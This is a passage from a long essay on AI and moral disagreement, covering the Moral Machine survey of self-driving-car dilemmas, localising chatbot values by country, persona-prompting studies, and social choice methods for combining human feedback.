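Under this approach, cars could also be more careful around children, whose movements are harder to predict. This gives the public some of what it wanted without putting a higher value on a child's life. It doesn't settle what a car should do when it must hit either a child or an adult.

More recent rules also focus on overall safety. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared way to test whether vehicles meet them. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make a documented case that their systems are safe.

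### The step from "people prefer it" to "it is right"

Suppose a legislator argues that cars should spare the young because most people want them to. This argument needs another premise connecting what most people want to what cars should do. The survey can't provide that premise, because visitors said what the car should do, not whether the most popular answer should become law. Several premises could make the connection, and each depends on different facts.

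| Missing premise | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The majority has the right to decide | The people affected had a fair say, and the decision violates nobody's rights |
| The majority is probably correct | People judge better than chance and don't all share the same errors |
| Overruling the majority would do harm | People would refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road |

Researchers who test language models often leave this premise out. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 datasets for testing such judgment. Many of those that use lay people's answers score a model's "accuracy" against them. "Agreement" would be a better word, because "accuracy" treats the answers as the moral truth. *ETHICS*, a widely reused dataset, is meant to represent theories such as utilitarianism and deontology, but its developers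 left much of the writing to anonymous online workers. A model that scores well on it may have learned what those workers think rather than what the theories imply.

### The case for public judgment

A rule for how self-driving cars act in emergencies affects everyone on the road, including people who never chose to ride in one. Awad and colleagues argue that neither engineers nor ethicists should set the rule alone. This is an argument about legitimacy, so it doesn't require the public to be wiser than the experts. People may have a claim to help make decisions about their own lives even if they decide badly.

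The same concern can also lead to the opposite conclusion. The Technical University of Munich's article *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* quotes Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission: "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". One way to prevent that is to let the public decide, and another is to forbid the program from choosing people by their characteristics, as the commission did.

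A more practical argument is about public trust. If self-driving cars prevent many accidents, a rule that puts people off using them could lead to more deaths than the rare dilemmas it covers. That would be a reason to take opinion into account even when it is mistaken. But the argument depends on how people would really behave, and choices in an online game are weak evidence of that. It also gives most influence to buyers, who may want a car that always protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

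Defenders of public judgment can also argue that there is no agreed moral authority to defer to instead. Philosophers disagree about sacrificial dilemmas, so a regulator who picks one philosopher's theory seems to choose arbitrarily, whereas counting votes at least treats people as equals. But a lack of recognised experts does not make the majority an expert. A vote can settle the law when nobody knows whether an act is wrong, but the act may still be wrong.

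### Discrimination and hasty answers

A majority can favour treating some people as worth less than others. Visitors to the Moral Machine saved executives more often than homeless people, and this preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may influence people's moral preferences. A car that followed local opinion would then expose poor people to a higher risk of death, on top of their other disadvantages. Awad told Inside Science, a news service, that experts "don't have to cater to the public's interest", especially when they find the public's preferences problematic.

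Age is a harder case than status or gender. Most people who are young later grow old, so someone who lives under a rule that favours the young benefits early in life and loses out later. The rule could therefore treat whole lives equally even though it treats people differently in any given accident. A woman who benefits from a rule that favours women, by contrast, will probably never be disadvantaged by it. The argument doesn't work for people who are already old when the rule begins, since they are disadvantaged without having benefited earlier. Even if the argument is sound, visitors to the Moral Machine may not have had it in mind.

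The survey's method is another reason for caution. Its participants were volunteers with internet access, and the team says policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. The pictures also left out most of what makes real accidents difficult. Participants knew for certain who would die and who was a child, a doctor or a criminal, while a car would have to rely on estimates.

Visitors also had to choose which group to save, even if they thought the car should ignore people's ages. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), gave people a third option, to treat the two sides equally, and most chose it. Public opinion may therefore be much closer to Rule 9 than the Moral Machine suggests. But "treat them equally" may be an easy answer for people who haven't considered what the car would then do, such as pick at random or always stay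 in its lane.

The Japanese students in Hashimoto and colleagues' experiment became less willing to pull the lever after more time to think and a short discussion, though the study can't show that either caused the change. A regulator who wants to follow public opinion would have to decide whether to count people's first answers or their later ones.

Awad and colleagues defend their data by noting that the national differences match known cultural groupings and economic measures, which random clicking would not produce. This is good evidence that the survey measured something real about its visitors, but it doesn't show that those visitors would stand by their answers after hearing objections.

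### Deliberation and a filter of rights

Supporters of public judgment can accept much of this criticism and ask for a deliberative process, in which people would learn how the cars work, hear from those at risk and give reasons before deciding. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend including the public in this way, both on dilemmas and on how cars should distribute everyday risk. An ordinary consultation gives people a say but doesn't require them to answer one another's arguments. For example, the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited comments on draft safety principles from anyone, with or without technical expertise. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), there are ten of these principles, which aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

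Deliberation has drawbacks too. People who discuss a dilemma face to face may adjust their answers to protect their reputations. They may also reach a considered conclusion that the rest of the public finds as objectionable as one imposed by experts. In that case deliberation would improve the judgment but do little to increase public trust.

Another option is to follow public opinion only within limits set by rights. Clausen and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI, in which principles constrain the human judgments that a system learns from. Applied to the Moral Machine, a right to equal treatment would exclude the preferences about gender, fitness, status and probably age, but keep the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer.

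This filter works well for status because few people would openly defend ranking executives above the homeless. It works less well for sacrificial dilemmas because people disagree about what the rights are. If each person has a right not to be killed to save others, the filter rules out the sacrifice even in Switch. If the right only forbids using someone as a means, the filter allows the sacrifice in Switch but not in Footbridge. Choosing the filter would therefore settle the dilemma before anyone consulted the public.

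In Germany, at least, the filter came from the constitution and the country's highest court, not just from the Commission's own opinion, although the Commission admits that the court's position is controversial among lawyers and philosophers. The constitution also has some claim to represent the public, arguably a better one than a website that people visited for fun. A German who accepts both the constitution and the sacrifice of an old man for a child may not have noticed that the two conflict.

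### What disagreement does and doesn't show

The clusters show that people in different countries disagree, or at least answer differently. Disagreement alone doesn't establish moral relativism, the view that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to some standard, such as a society's. Some readers take it as evidence for relativism, but people also disagree about facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Different verdicts also don't always reflect different principles. For example, some of the Yali farmers in Papua refused the sacrifice because they feared revenge killings.

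If relativism is true, surveys matter more, because what a society accepts helps determine what is right there. But a society's standards include its laws and the principles its members use to criticise one another, and the majority's survey answers may conflict with both. Relativism also has trouble explaining how reformers can be right. In a society that ranks the rich above the poor, someone who argues for equality would be wrong by that society's standard, however good the argument. And relativism doesn't oblige a developer to respect other societies' standards, because that obligation would also hold only relative to some standard.

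Other philosophers hold that some moral answers are correct whatever anyone believes. In Footbridge, the majorities in Vietnam and China gave opposite answers. On this view, if everyone understood the question the same way and the facts were the same, at least one of those majorities was wrong, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

On this view, a majority can still be evidence. The mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that if people judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If 10,001 people each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A larger survey makes the outcome more certain in both cases, so collecting 40 million decisions can't correct a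 bias that most people share.

Agreement between very different countries is better evidence that a moral judgment is correct than agreement within one country, because local biases should partly cancel out. The preference for saving more lives has some of this support. But an error rooted in human psychology would appear everywhere. For example, people in every cluster object to the use of force, but philosophers still dispute whether force matters morally.

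Many people are unsure which moral theory is right, and a regulator may be too. One proposal is to weigh each theory's verdict by its probability, as one might with uncertain forecasts. Suppose a regulator gives 60% to a theory on which diverting the trolley in Switch gains four lives on balance, and 40% to one on which it is a serious wrong. If the wrong is as bad as losing *w* lives, then:

Expected value of diverting = 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × *w*

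Diverting is better when *w* is 5, because the result is +0.4, but leaving the switch alone is better when *w* is 10, because the result is −1.6. The regulator is more confident in the first theory in both cases, yet the decision depends on how bad the killing is under the second. There is no agreed way to measure the two theories on the same scale, and some defenders of absolute prohibitions would reject any finite value of *w*.

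A regulator can't simply use survey percentages as the probabilities in this calculation. In Switch, 82% of German respondents accepted the sacrifice, but that doesn't make utilitarianism 82% likely to be true, since the doctrine of double effect permits the same act. Disagreement should make a regulator less confident when the people who disagree are equally well informed and have thought equally hard. A considered objection from one person who would bear the risk may be a better reason for doubt than thousands of quick survey answers.

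### Fair principles without an agreed theory

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and give it to machines. These principles might come from what different traditions already agree on, such as human rights, or from methods of combining people's opinions. They might also be the principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

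The equal-risk argument in the German report works much like the veil of ignorance. People who didn't know whether they would be cyclists or pedestrians might well choose the rule that kills fewer. But once people know which they are, the cyclists in the example have a complaint, and defenders of the veil have to explain why a choice the cyclists never made should bind them.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), arguing that a system's operation needs a justification that the people it affects could accept, and that AI should be aligned with principles that result from a fair process. Neither the Moral Machine nor the German commission passes that test. Millions of people took part in the Moral Machine, but they never had to justify their choices to those who would lose out because of them. The commission gave reasons, but it had only fourteen members,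 two of whom worked for carmakers.

Fairness is a moral value too, so this approach doesn't escape disagreement. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong will not change their mind just because a fair process permitted it. Gabriel's approach only needs people who lose the argument about sacrifice to still accept how the decision was made. Whether enough people would do so when lives are at stake is partly an empirical question, which neither the Moral Machine nor the trolley surveys tested.

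## Should a system follow the moral views of the country where it is used?

Localisation means giving a system different moral defaults in different countries or languages. If people can't agree about sacrifice, localisation might leave fewer of them with defaults they disagree with. A localised chatbot might approve of pushing the stranger when used in Vietnam, where most respondents to the Moral Machine would push, and object in China, where most would not.

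Companies already localise some of what their systems do. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. It also says AI needs to reflect "cultural norms and values", but does not say whether these include views on sacrificing some people to save others.

### The case for localisation

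According to the argument from self-determination, a country that makes its own laws on euthanasia and organ donation has a claim to decide what machines may do in its hospitals and on its roads. If a foreign company sets the moral defaults, citizens can't vote it out. Few countries can build their own advanced models, and OpenAI says governments therefore want systems they can help build, not just translated ones.

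Law and professional ethics provide a more practical reason to follow local views. Suppose a hospital program recommends taking a ventilator from one patient to save two others. Acting on that recommendation might follow medical guidelines in one country and expose doctors to prosecution in another. But a country's law can conflict with its public opinion, as Germany's rule against choosing crash victims by age probably does. A developer who wants to follow local views then has to choose between them.

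Localisation might also increase trust. A chatbot that shocks its users on one moral question might lose their trust on others. In Everett and colleagues' pandemic study, people had less trust in political leaders who endorsed instrumental harm.

Defenders of localisation also argue that refusing to localise is not neutral, because a "universal" default is really the view of a few rich countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people around the world on psychological tests. The models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. The more a society differed from these, the less the models resembled its people, with a correlation of −.70. The tests covered thinking in general rather than sacrifice, and the models are now old. But *EvalMORAAL* (2025), which compared 20 models with survey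 answers on moral topics, also found a closer match in Western regions than elsewhere.

The default doesn't represent everyone in rich countries either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose between chatbot responses to everyday requests. Some responses expressed traditional and religious values and others secular ones, and some stressed security while others stressed self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Many Americans preferred other responses. Replacing this default with a national average could leave out just as many people in each country.

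### Disagreement within countries

Moral views vary much more within countries than between them. In *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 50,396 people in 67 countries about how central morality is to their self-image, how highly they value cooperative behaviour, how many beings they think deserve moral concern, and how much they would give to charity. By the paper's figures, differences between countries account for 4% to 12% of the variation in these measures, after adjusting for age, gender, social status and national inequality. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) likewise found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

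Differences between groups within a country can also be nearly as large as those between countries. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, the gap between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries. The comparison probably understates the importance of nationality, because all four countries are Asian and because noise in the averages of small groups makes the gaps between those groups look larger.

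Localisation can make a difference even when most disagreement is among people in the same country. Suppose 60% of people in one country accept a sacrifice and 40% in another, equally large country do, so the majorities disagree. Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, the overall average is 0.5, and the variance of all the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. That is only 4% of the total, and the other 96% is disagreement within countries.

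A system that gives the same answer in both countries matches the views of 60% of people in one and 40% in the other, or 50% overall. A system that follows the majority in each country matches the views of 60% overall, or ten more people in every hundred, even though nationality explains only 4% of the variation.

However, it still gives 40% of people in each country an answer they reject, and agreeing with more people doesn't make an answer right. The gain also depends on the two majorities being on opposite sides. If the rates were 80% and 60%, the gap would still be 20 points, but a single yes would match 70% of people and localisation would add nothing. The same calculation with figures from the Moral Machine, counting each country equally, gives these results:

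| Case and countries | Acceptance | People matched by the best single answer | People matched by local majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Germany and China | 82% and 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Footbridge, Germany and China | 49% and 32% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Footbridge, Vietnam and China | 66% and 32% | 51% | 67% |

The well-known gap between China and the West would not change a yes-or-no default in either case. Adapting the default to local views would change it only in the third row, which depends on a Vietnamese figure from people who read the dilemma in another language.

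National scores may also be too unreliable to tune a system to. Besides the problems of translation, the Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part and were mostly young men. The samples could also be small. Awad and colleagues accepted countries with as few as 200 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way when opinion is almost evenly split. The average for Footbridge across the 42 countries was 51%, and in a country close to that average, 200 responses wouldn't be enough to tell which answer the majority prefers. A defender of using national scores can reply that keeping the existing default also means choosing a target, with even less evidence behind it. That is a good reason to run better surveys, but it doesn't justify tuning a system to a majority that may not exist.

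Every national law goes against some people's views, which is the usual reply to the objection about minorities. But people who lose a vote on a law can campaign to repeal it or challenge it in court. They can do neither with a default that a company takes from a survey, unless the country's institutions adopt it.

### Governments that define the local morality

When a company adapts a system to a country's views, the government may decide what those views are. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with an Emirati company on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global version would remain available in the country, with restrictions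 on content that Emirati law prohibits.

OpenAI's localisation policy, published the same day, rules out the use of OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance in any deployment. In OpenAI's consumer products, localisation may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must give the type of information removed and the reason.

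These rules offer less protection on moral questions than on factual ones. Whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five is not a question of fact, so a government could ask for a different answer without asking ChatGPT to misstate facts. The rules about facts and omissions also apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products, which may not include a version built for a government.

A local standard can come from a country's residents as well as its government. Sri Lanka has no single official framework of national values, so the *LKValues* project (2026) surveyed people there in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Surveys like this make it harder for a ministry to present its own preferences as the nation's, but a government can still make its preferred defaults a condition of doing business in the country.

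### People affected across borders

The people affected by a system's decision may not live in the country whose views it follows. A doctor in one country may advise a patient in another, and a self-driving car may cross a border. In such cases, courts often apply the law of the place where the harm happens. A developer could do the same for physical actions, so that a car would follow German rules on German roads wherever its passengers were from.

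That solution works less well for impartial beneficence, because many of the people who need help live abroad. Going by Bai and colleagues' survey, a chatbot that followed national opinion would tell Spaniards that they owe more to the world's poor than Americans do. The poor would have no say in either answer. A defender of localisation could reply that advice binds nobody and that voters already decide how much foreign aid their country gives, but this reply can't justify harming foreigners. If an AI agent operating in one country kills someone in another, a majority vote in the first country doesn't justify the killing to the victim's family.

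### Country prompts and personas

The simplest way to adapt a model is to name a country in the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several ways of doing so on questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers told a model that the user came from a given country, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They then measured how much closer the answers came to the national survey results than the model's answers in English with no country named. A negative figure in the table means that the answers moved further from the survey results.

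| Model | Local language only | Told the user's country | Answers as a local person | Predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

A single answer can't match the full range of opinion in a population, so no model could score 100%. Even allowing for that, telling a model where the user lives did little to bring its answers closer to national opinion. Three of the four models came closest when asked to predict that opinion, although Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions. The improvements were mostly in subjects such as religion and gender roles, and the questions did not include trolley cases.

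In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave language models different personas and tested them on 10,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars. The personas came in contrasting pairs, such as Eastern and Western nationalities or conservatives and progressives. The models' choices differed more between paired personas than people's choices do between the same groups, especially when the trait was political. GPT-4o normally favored saving people of high status, but a progressive persona reversed that preference. None of the human groups reversed any of the nine preferences measured. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may exaggerate these differences less.

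In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such caricatures by combining several personas, without retraining the model. They used World Values Survey data to describe a young, a middle-aged, an older and an average person from each country. For each dilemma, their method measures how strongly the model prefers one option under each description and averages the four results. It also pulls later decisions towards the country's running average.

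The team tested seven models on self-driving car dilemmas in 20 countries, using the misalignment score from Jin and colleagues' multilingual test. Misalignment fell by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. For Microsoft's Phi-4, it fell from 0.454 to 0.346, compared with 0.452 for a prompt that only described the country's values.

Most of this improvement may have little to do with culture. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave a small Qwen model personas from the wrong country, misalignment rose by at most 0.003. The total improvement was at least 0.067, so at least 95% of the benefit remained. With a larger Qwen model, using the wrong country raised misalignment by more, about 0.02. But the method's total improvement for that model was 0.07 against one set of unsteered answers and less than 0.01 against another.

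This is probably because the score, as in Jin and colleagues' test, penalises all-or-nothing answers. Averaging several personas makes the model's answers less extreme, which can bring them closer to those of people in almost any country without adding any information about those people.

### Stereotypes

A model that tries to follow a country's moral views may follow a stereotype of them instead. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and gave stereotyped estimates for the others, especially those in the Middle East. Using the local language didn't solve the problem. The team also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the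 main language, and the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

Yao and colleagues found a related bias. They asked participants for their own views and for what they thought their community expected. When models answered as members of a culture, their answers were usually closer to these perceived expectations than to participants' own views. The models' answers also varied less than people's, and were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. In Singapore, they matched the answers of Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. A localised system with these faults would repeat what people think their culture believes, and minorities and older people would be the least likely to find their own views in it.

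### Local models and local data

Some countries may prefer models built by local companies, but researchers disagree about how much where a model is built affects its values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflected the values of the countries where they were developed, and that the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference. But *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that American values persisted in Chinese models.

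How developers handle their training data may matter more than where they work. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, whose developers filtered out data that reflected specifically American views. The model then did worse on tests of alignment with American values. Yao and colleagues tested regional models and models that other teams had tuned to particular cultures. Both kinds also fell well short of a random sample of local people.

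Developers can also train models on judgments from real people, which is the best answer to the charge of stereotyping. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, with each rating linked to a profile of the person who gave it. It includes samples that match the British and American censuses. Zhang and colleagues later released Community Alignment, a larger dataset from five countries:

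| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between responses | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number per participant | 19 | 67 |

The main reason for a new dataset was that the responses in PRISM came from 21 models that tend to express similar values, and people can't show a preference for a view that none of the options contains. For example, a religious person who has lost a relative may want a response that draws on faith, but can't show this if all four responses are secular. For Community Alignment, the team therefore told a model to write its responses together and make them represent diverse values. In the team's tests, this raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%.

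To test how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour particular values, using either PRISM's original responses or new, more varied responses to the same prompts. Models trained on the original responses reflected the intended values better than the untrained version only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With the varied responses, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. However, GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred responses during training and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that varied responses make values easier to teach, but not whether the trained models would satisfy people in any country.

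Preferences between responses are also an imprecise guide to values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave in PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. General values questionnaires are no easy substitute. In data Yao and colleagues collected themselves, a person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Developers who want to know what people in a country think about sacrificing some people to save others will probably have to ask them about it directly.

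### Adapting to a country or to a person

Unlike localisation, which relies on where users are, personalisation relies on what they have said about themselves. In the two-country example, a default that follows the local majority is wrong for 40% of people. A system that asked each user could match the views of nearly all of them without knowing their country. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend using people's stated preferences where possible, and say that a system should never infer a person's values from their nationality.

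Personalisation has coverage problems too. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) tested how well models served individual users with known profiles. Depending on the model, the success rate was 83% to 95% for users born in Portugal but 6% to 28% for those born in Brazil. The Brazilian percentages could come from as few as 18 cases, so they are weak evidence about Brazil as a whole.

A more basic difficulty is that the user in a sacrificial dilemma is usually not the person who would die. Someone deciding whether to donate their own kidney can reasonably expect advice that starts from their own values, but someone who wants to push a stranger off a bridge does not gain the right to do so by telling a chatbot that they approve of it. Yao and colleagues similarly argue that, in social situations generally, the right behaviour also depends on relationships and shared expectations. They propose cultural communities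 as a level between the individual and humanity.

The arguments from self-determination and law are about rules that people share, so they support following a country's rules when a system acts in its hospitals or on its roads. They are much weaker reasons for a chatbot to change its moral opinions from country to country. A traveller who flies from Hanoi to Beijing keeps the same convictions, but needs to know that the law and most people's expectations are different there.

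## Can one common standard be agreed across countries?

For a chatbot to give the same moral advice in Hanoi and Beijing, someone has to decide what that advice is. A company could count people's answers, look for rules that people with different moralities already accept, or ask members of the public to write the rules. These methods all work best on questions where countries largely agree. They can rule out some standards for sacrifice, but none has yet settled when a machine may harm one person to save several.

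### Whose answers count, and for how much

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). Changing the weights can change the result. Suppose a survey asks people in three invented countries whether a machine may sacrifice one person to save five.

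| Country | Population | Share who accept the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 60% |
| B | 900 million | 35% |
| C | 50 million | 55% |

If each country counts equally, average acceptance is 50%, and two of the three countries permit the act. If each person counts equally, acceptance is (100 × 60% + 900 × 35% + 50 × 55%) / 1,050, or 38%, and the machine may not do it. A company might instead weight the answers by where its users live. With 60 million users in country A and 20 million in each of the others, the same answers give 54% acceptance, and the machine may do it.

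Counting countries equally stops one large country from deciding for everyone, but it gives a citizen of C 18 times as much influence as a citizen of B. Counting people equally removes that imbalance, but then B decides alone, because even if everyone in A and C accepted the sacrifice, overall acceptance would reach only 44%. Weighting by users is convenient for a company, but it leaves out people who don't use the product and might still be harmed by it.

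### What social choice theory can settle

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers need it because they already combine people's preferences, often without saying how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a chatbot's responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences by giving each response a single score. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly. When the raters disagree, the score combines their preferences by a rule that nobody openly chose.

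The theory's best-known result is a warning. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

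Most voting methods violate the third condition, but in different ways, so they can pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues show this with 23 invented voters and three options. Suppose the options are rules for a machine: allow the sacrifice in both Switch and Footbridge, in Switch only, or in neither.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
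| 4 | Both | Switch only | Neither |
| 4 | Both | Neither | Switch only |
| 9 | Switch only | Neither | Both |
| 4 | Neither | Both | Switch only |
| 2 | Neither | Switch only | Both |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. "Neither" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "Switch only" and 20 for "Both".

Instant runoff eliminates "Neither", which has the fewest first-choice votes, and transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice. "Both" then beats "Switch only" by 12 to 11.

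A method called ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Voters prefer "Both" to "Switch only" by 12 to 11, "Switch only" to "Neither" by 13 to 10, and "Neither" to "Both" by 15 to 8, so every option loses to another. The method drops the narrowest majority, 12 to 11, so "Switch only" wins.

The methods give different results because eight voters put "Switch only" last. These voters may see no moral difference between the two cases. If they made it their second choice, "Switch only" would win under all three methods. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences can't form a cycle if the options lie on a scale, here from strict to permissive, and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. So Arrow's result need not prevent agreement on a rule about sacrifice. Trolley surveys can't show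 how many people fit Black's condition, because respondents judge each case separately and aren't asked which rule they would accept as a compromise. Someone would also still have to choose the weights, which determine who the middle voter is.

Near-duplicate responses can also change the outcome. Suppose 52% of raters favour a response that forbids pushing the stranger and 48% favour one that allows it. If the chatbot offers the first response in two wordings and each rater picks one favourite, the 52% may split evenly between the two, and the response that allows pushing would win with 48%. Chatbots easily produce near-duplicates. According to Conitzer and colleagues, some standard training methods in effect use the Borda count, which near-duplicates badly affect.

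Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, but people may also do so if they know a survey will decide what every machine may do. Suppose three people honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way.

Conitzer and colleagues propose having a panel rank the same responses, then combining its members' rankings by an openly chosen method before training. Alternatively, a model could predict how people with different backgrounds would rate each response, and developers could combine the predictions in proportion to the population affected. With either proposal, critics could see the weights and argue about them. But mathematics can't settle who belongs to the affected population or whether experienced raters should count for more than others. Conitzer and colleagues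 leave the question about experience open. The second proposal also relies on models to predict the views of people in many countries, and so far their predictions have been poor outside the West.

### Rules that people accept for different reasons

A vote produces a losing side, so some philosophers look for rules that nearly everyone can accept. John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on shared principles among people whose wider moral or religious beliefs differ. For example, a Catholic, a utilitarian and a Yali farmer might all support a rule against machines pushing people off bridges to save others. The Catholic might object to using the victim as a means, the utilitarian might reason that machines make mistakes and the public would stop trusting them, and the farmer might fear that the victim's relatives would take revenge.

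The best-supported candidate for common ground is the order in which people accept the trolley cases. In all 42 countries of the Moral Machine survey, Switch was the most accepted and Footbridge the least. This counts against any standard that allows the push in Footbridge but forbids diverting the trolley in Switch. However, the order is compatible with allowing all three sacrifices, some of them or none. Which ones a standard allows depends on how much agreement it requires, since average acceptance in the survey was 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge.

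| Acceptance required | Sacrifices allowed |
|---|---|
| More than half | Switch, Loop and Footbridge |
| At least two thirds | Switch and Loop |
| At least three quarters | Switch |
| At least nine tenths | None |

The pandemic study of trust in political leaders has the same limitation. Its main result, which held in all 22 countries, suggests that a machine should endorse harm less readily than it endorses impartial help, but not how much less readily.

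People agree more clearly about harm to foreigners. In Bai and colleagues' eight-country survey, 95% of people leaned towards taking it as seriously as harm to fellow citizens, so it seems few people would object to a rule that a machine must not choose a victim for being a foreigner. Views on sharing money were too divided to support a similar rule about aid.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for common ground in conduct rather than theory. It trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes the document's aim that Claude be ethical in a way that "many humans across ethical traditions would recognize as nuanced, sensible". This approach may work well for advice, since people can respect a careful answer they disagree with. It is less helpful when a machine controls a trolley's path, because the machine must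 either divert the trolley or not, however sensibly it reasons.

### Human rights as a ready-made minimum

Human rights are the most developed attempt to agree on a common moral standard across countries. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions of them in the 1940s, reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

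Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The much longer version published in January 2026 never uses the words "human rights", although it covers some of the same values, such as privacy and political freedom. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, think the omission was a mistake. They argue that human rights would have given a system used worldwide an internationally legitimate foundation and a common language across legal systems. They would also add serious human rights harms to the constitution's seven absolute prohibitions, which cover acts such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

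The usual objection is that human rights are contested too. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, 48 states voted for it and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but insisted that national and regional differences be taken into account when applying them. A defender can reply that almost every state has since ratified some binding human rights treaty, and that the governments that dispute a right are often the ones accused of violating it, so their objections are weak evidence of what their citizens think.

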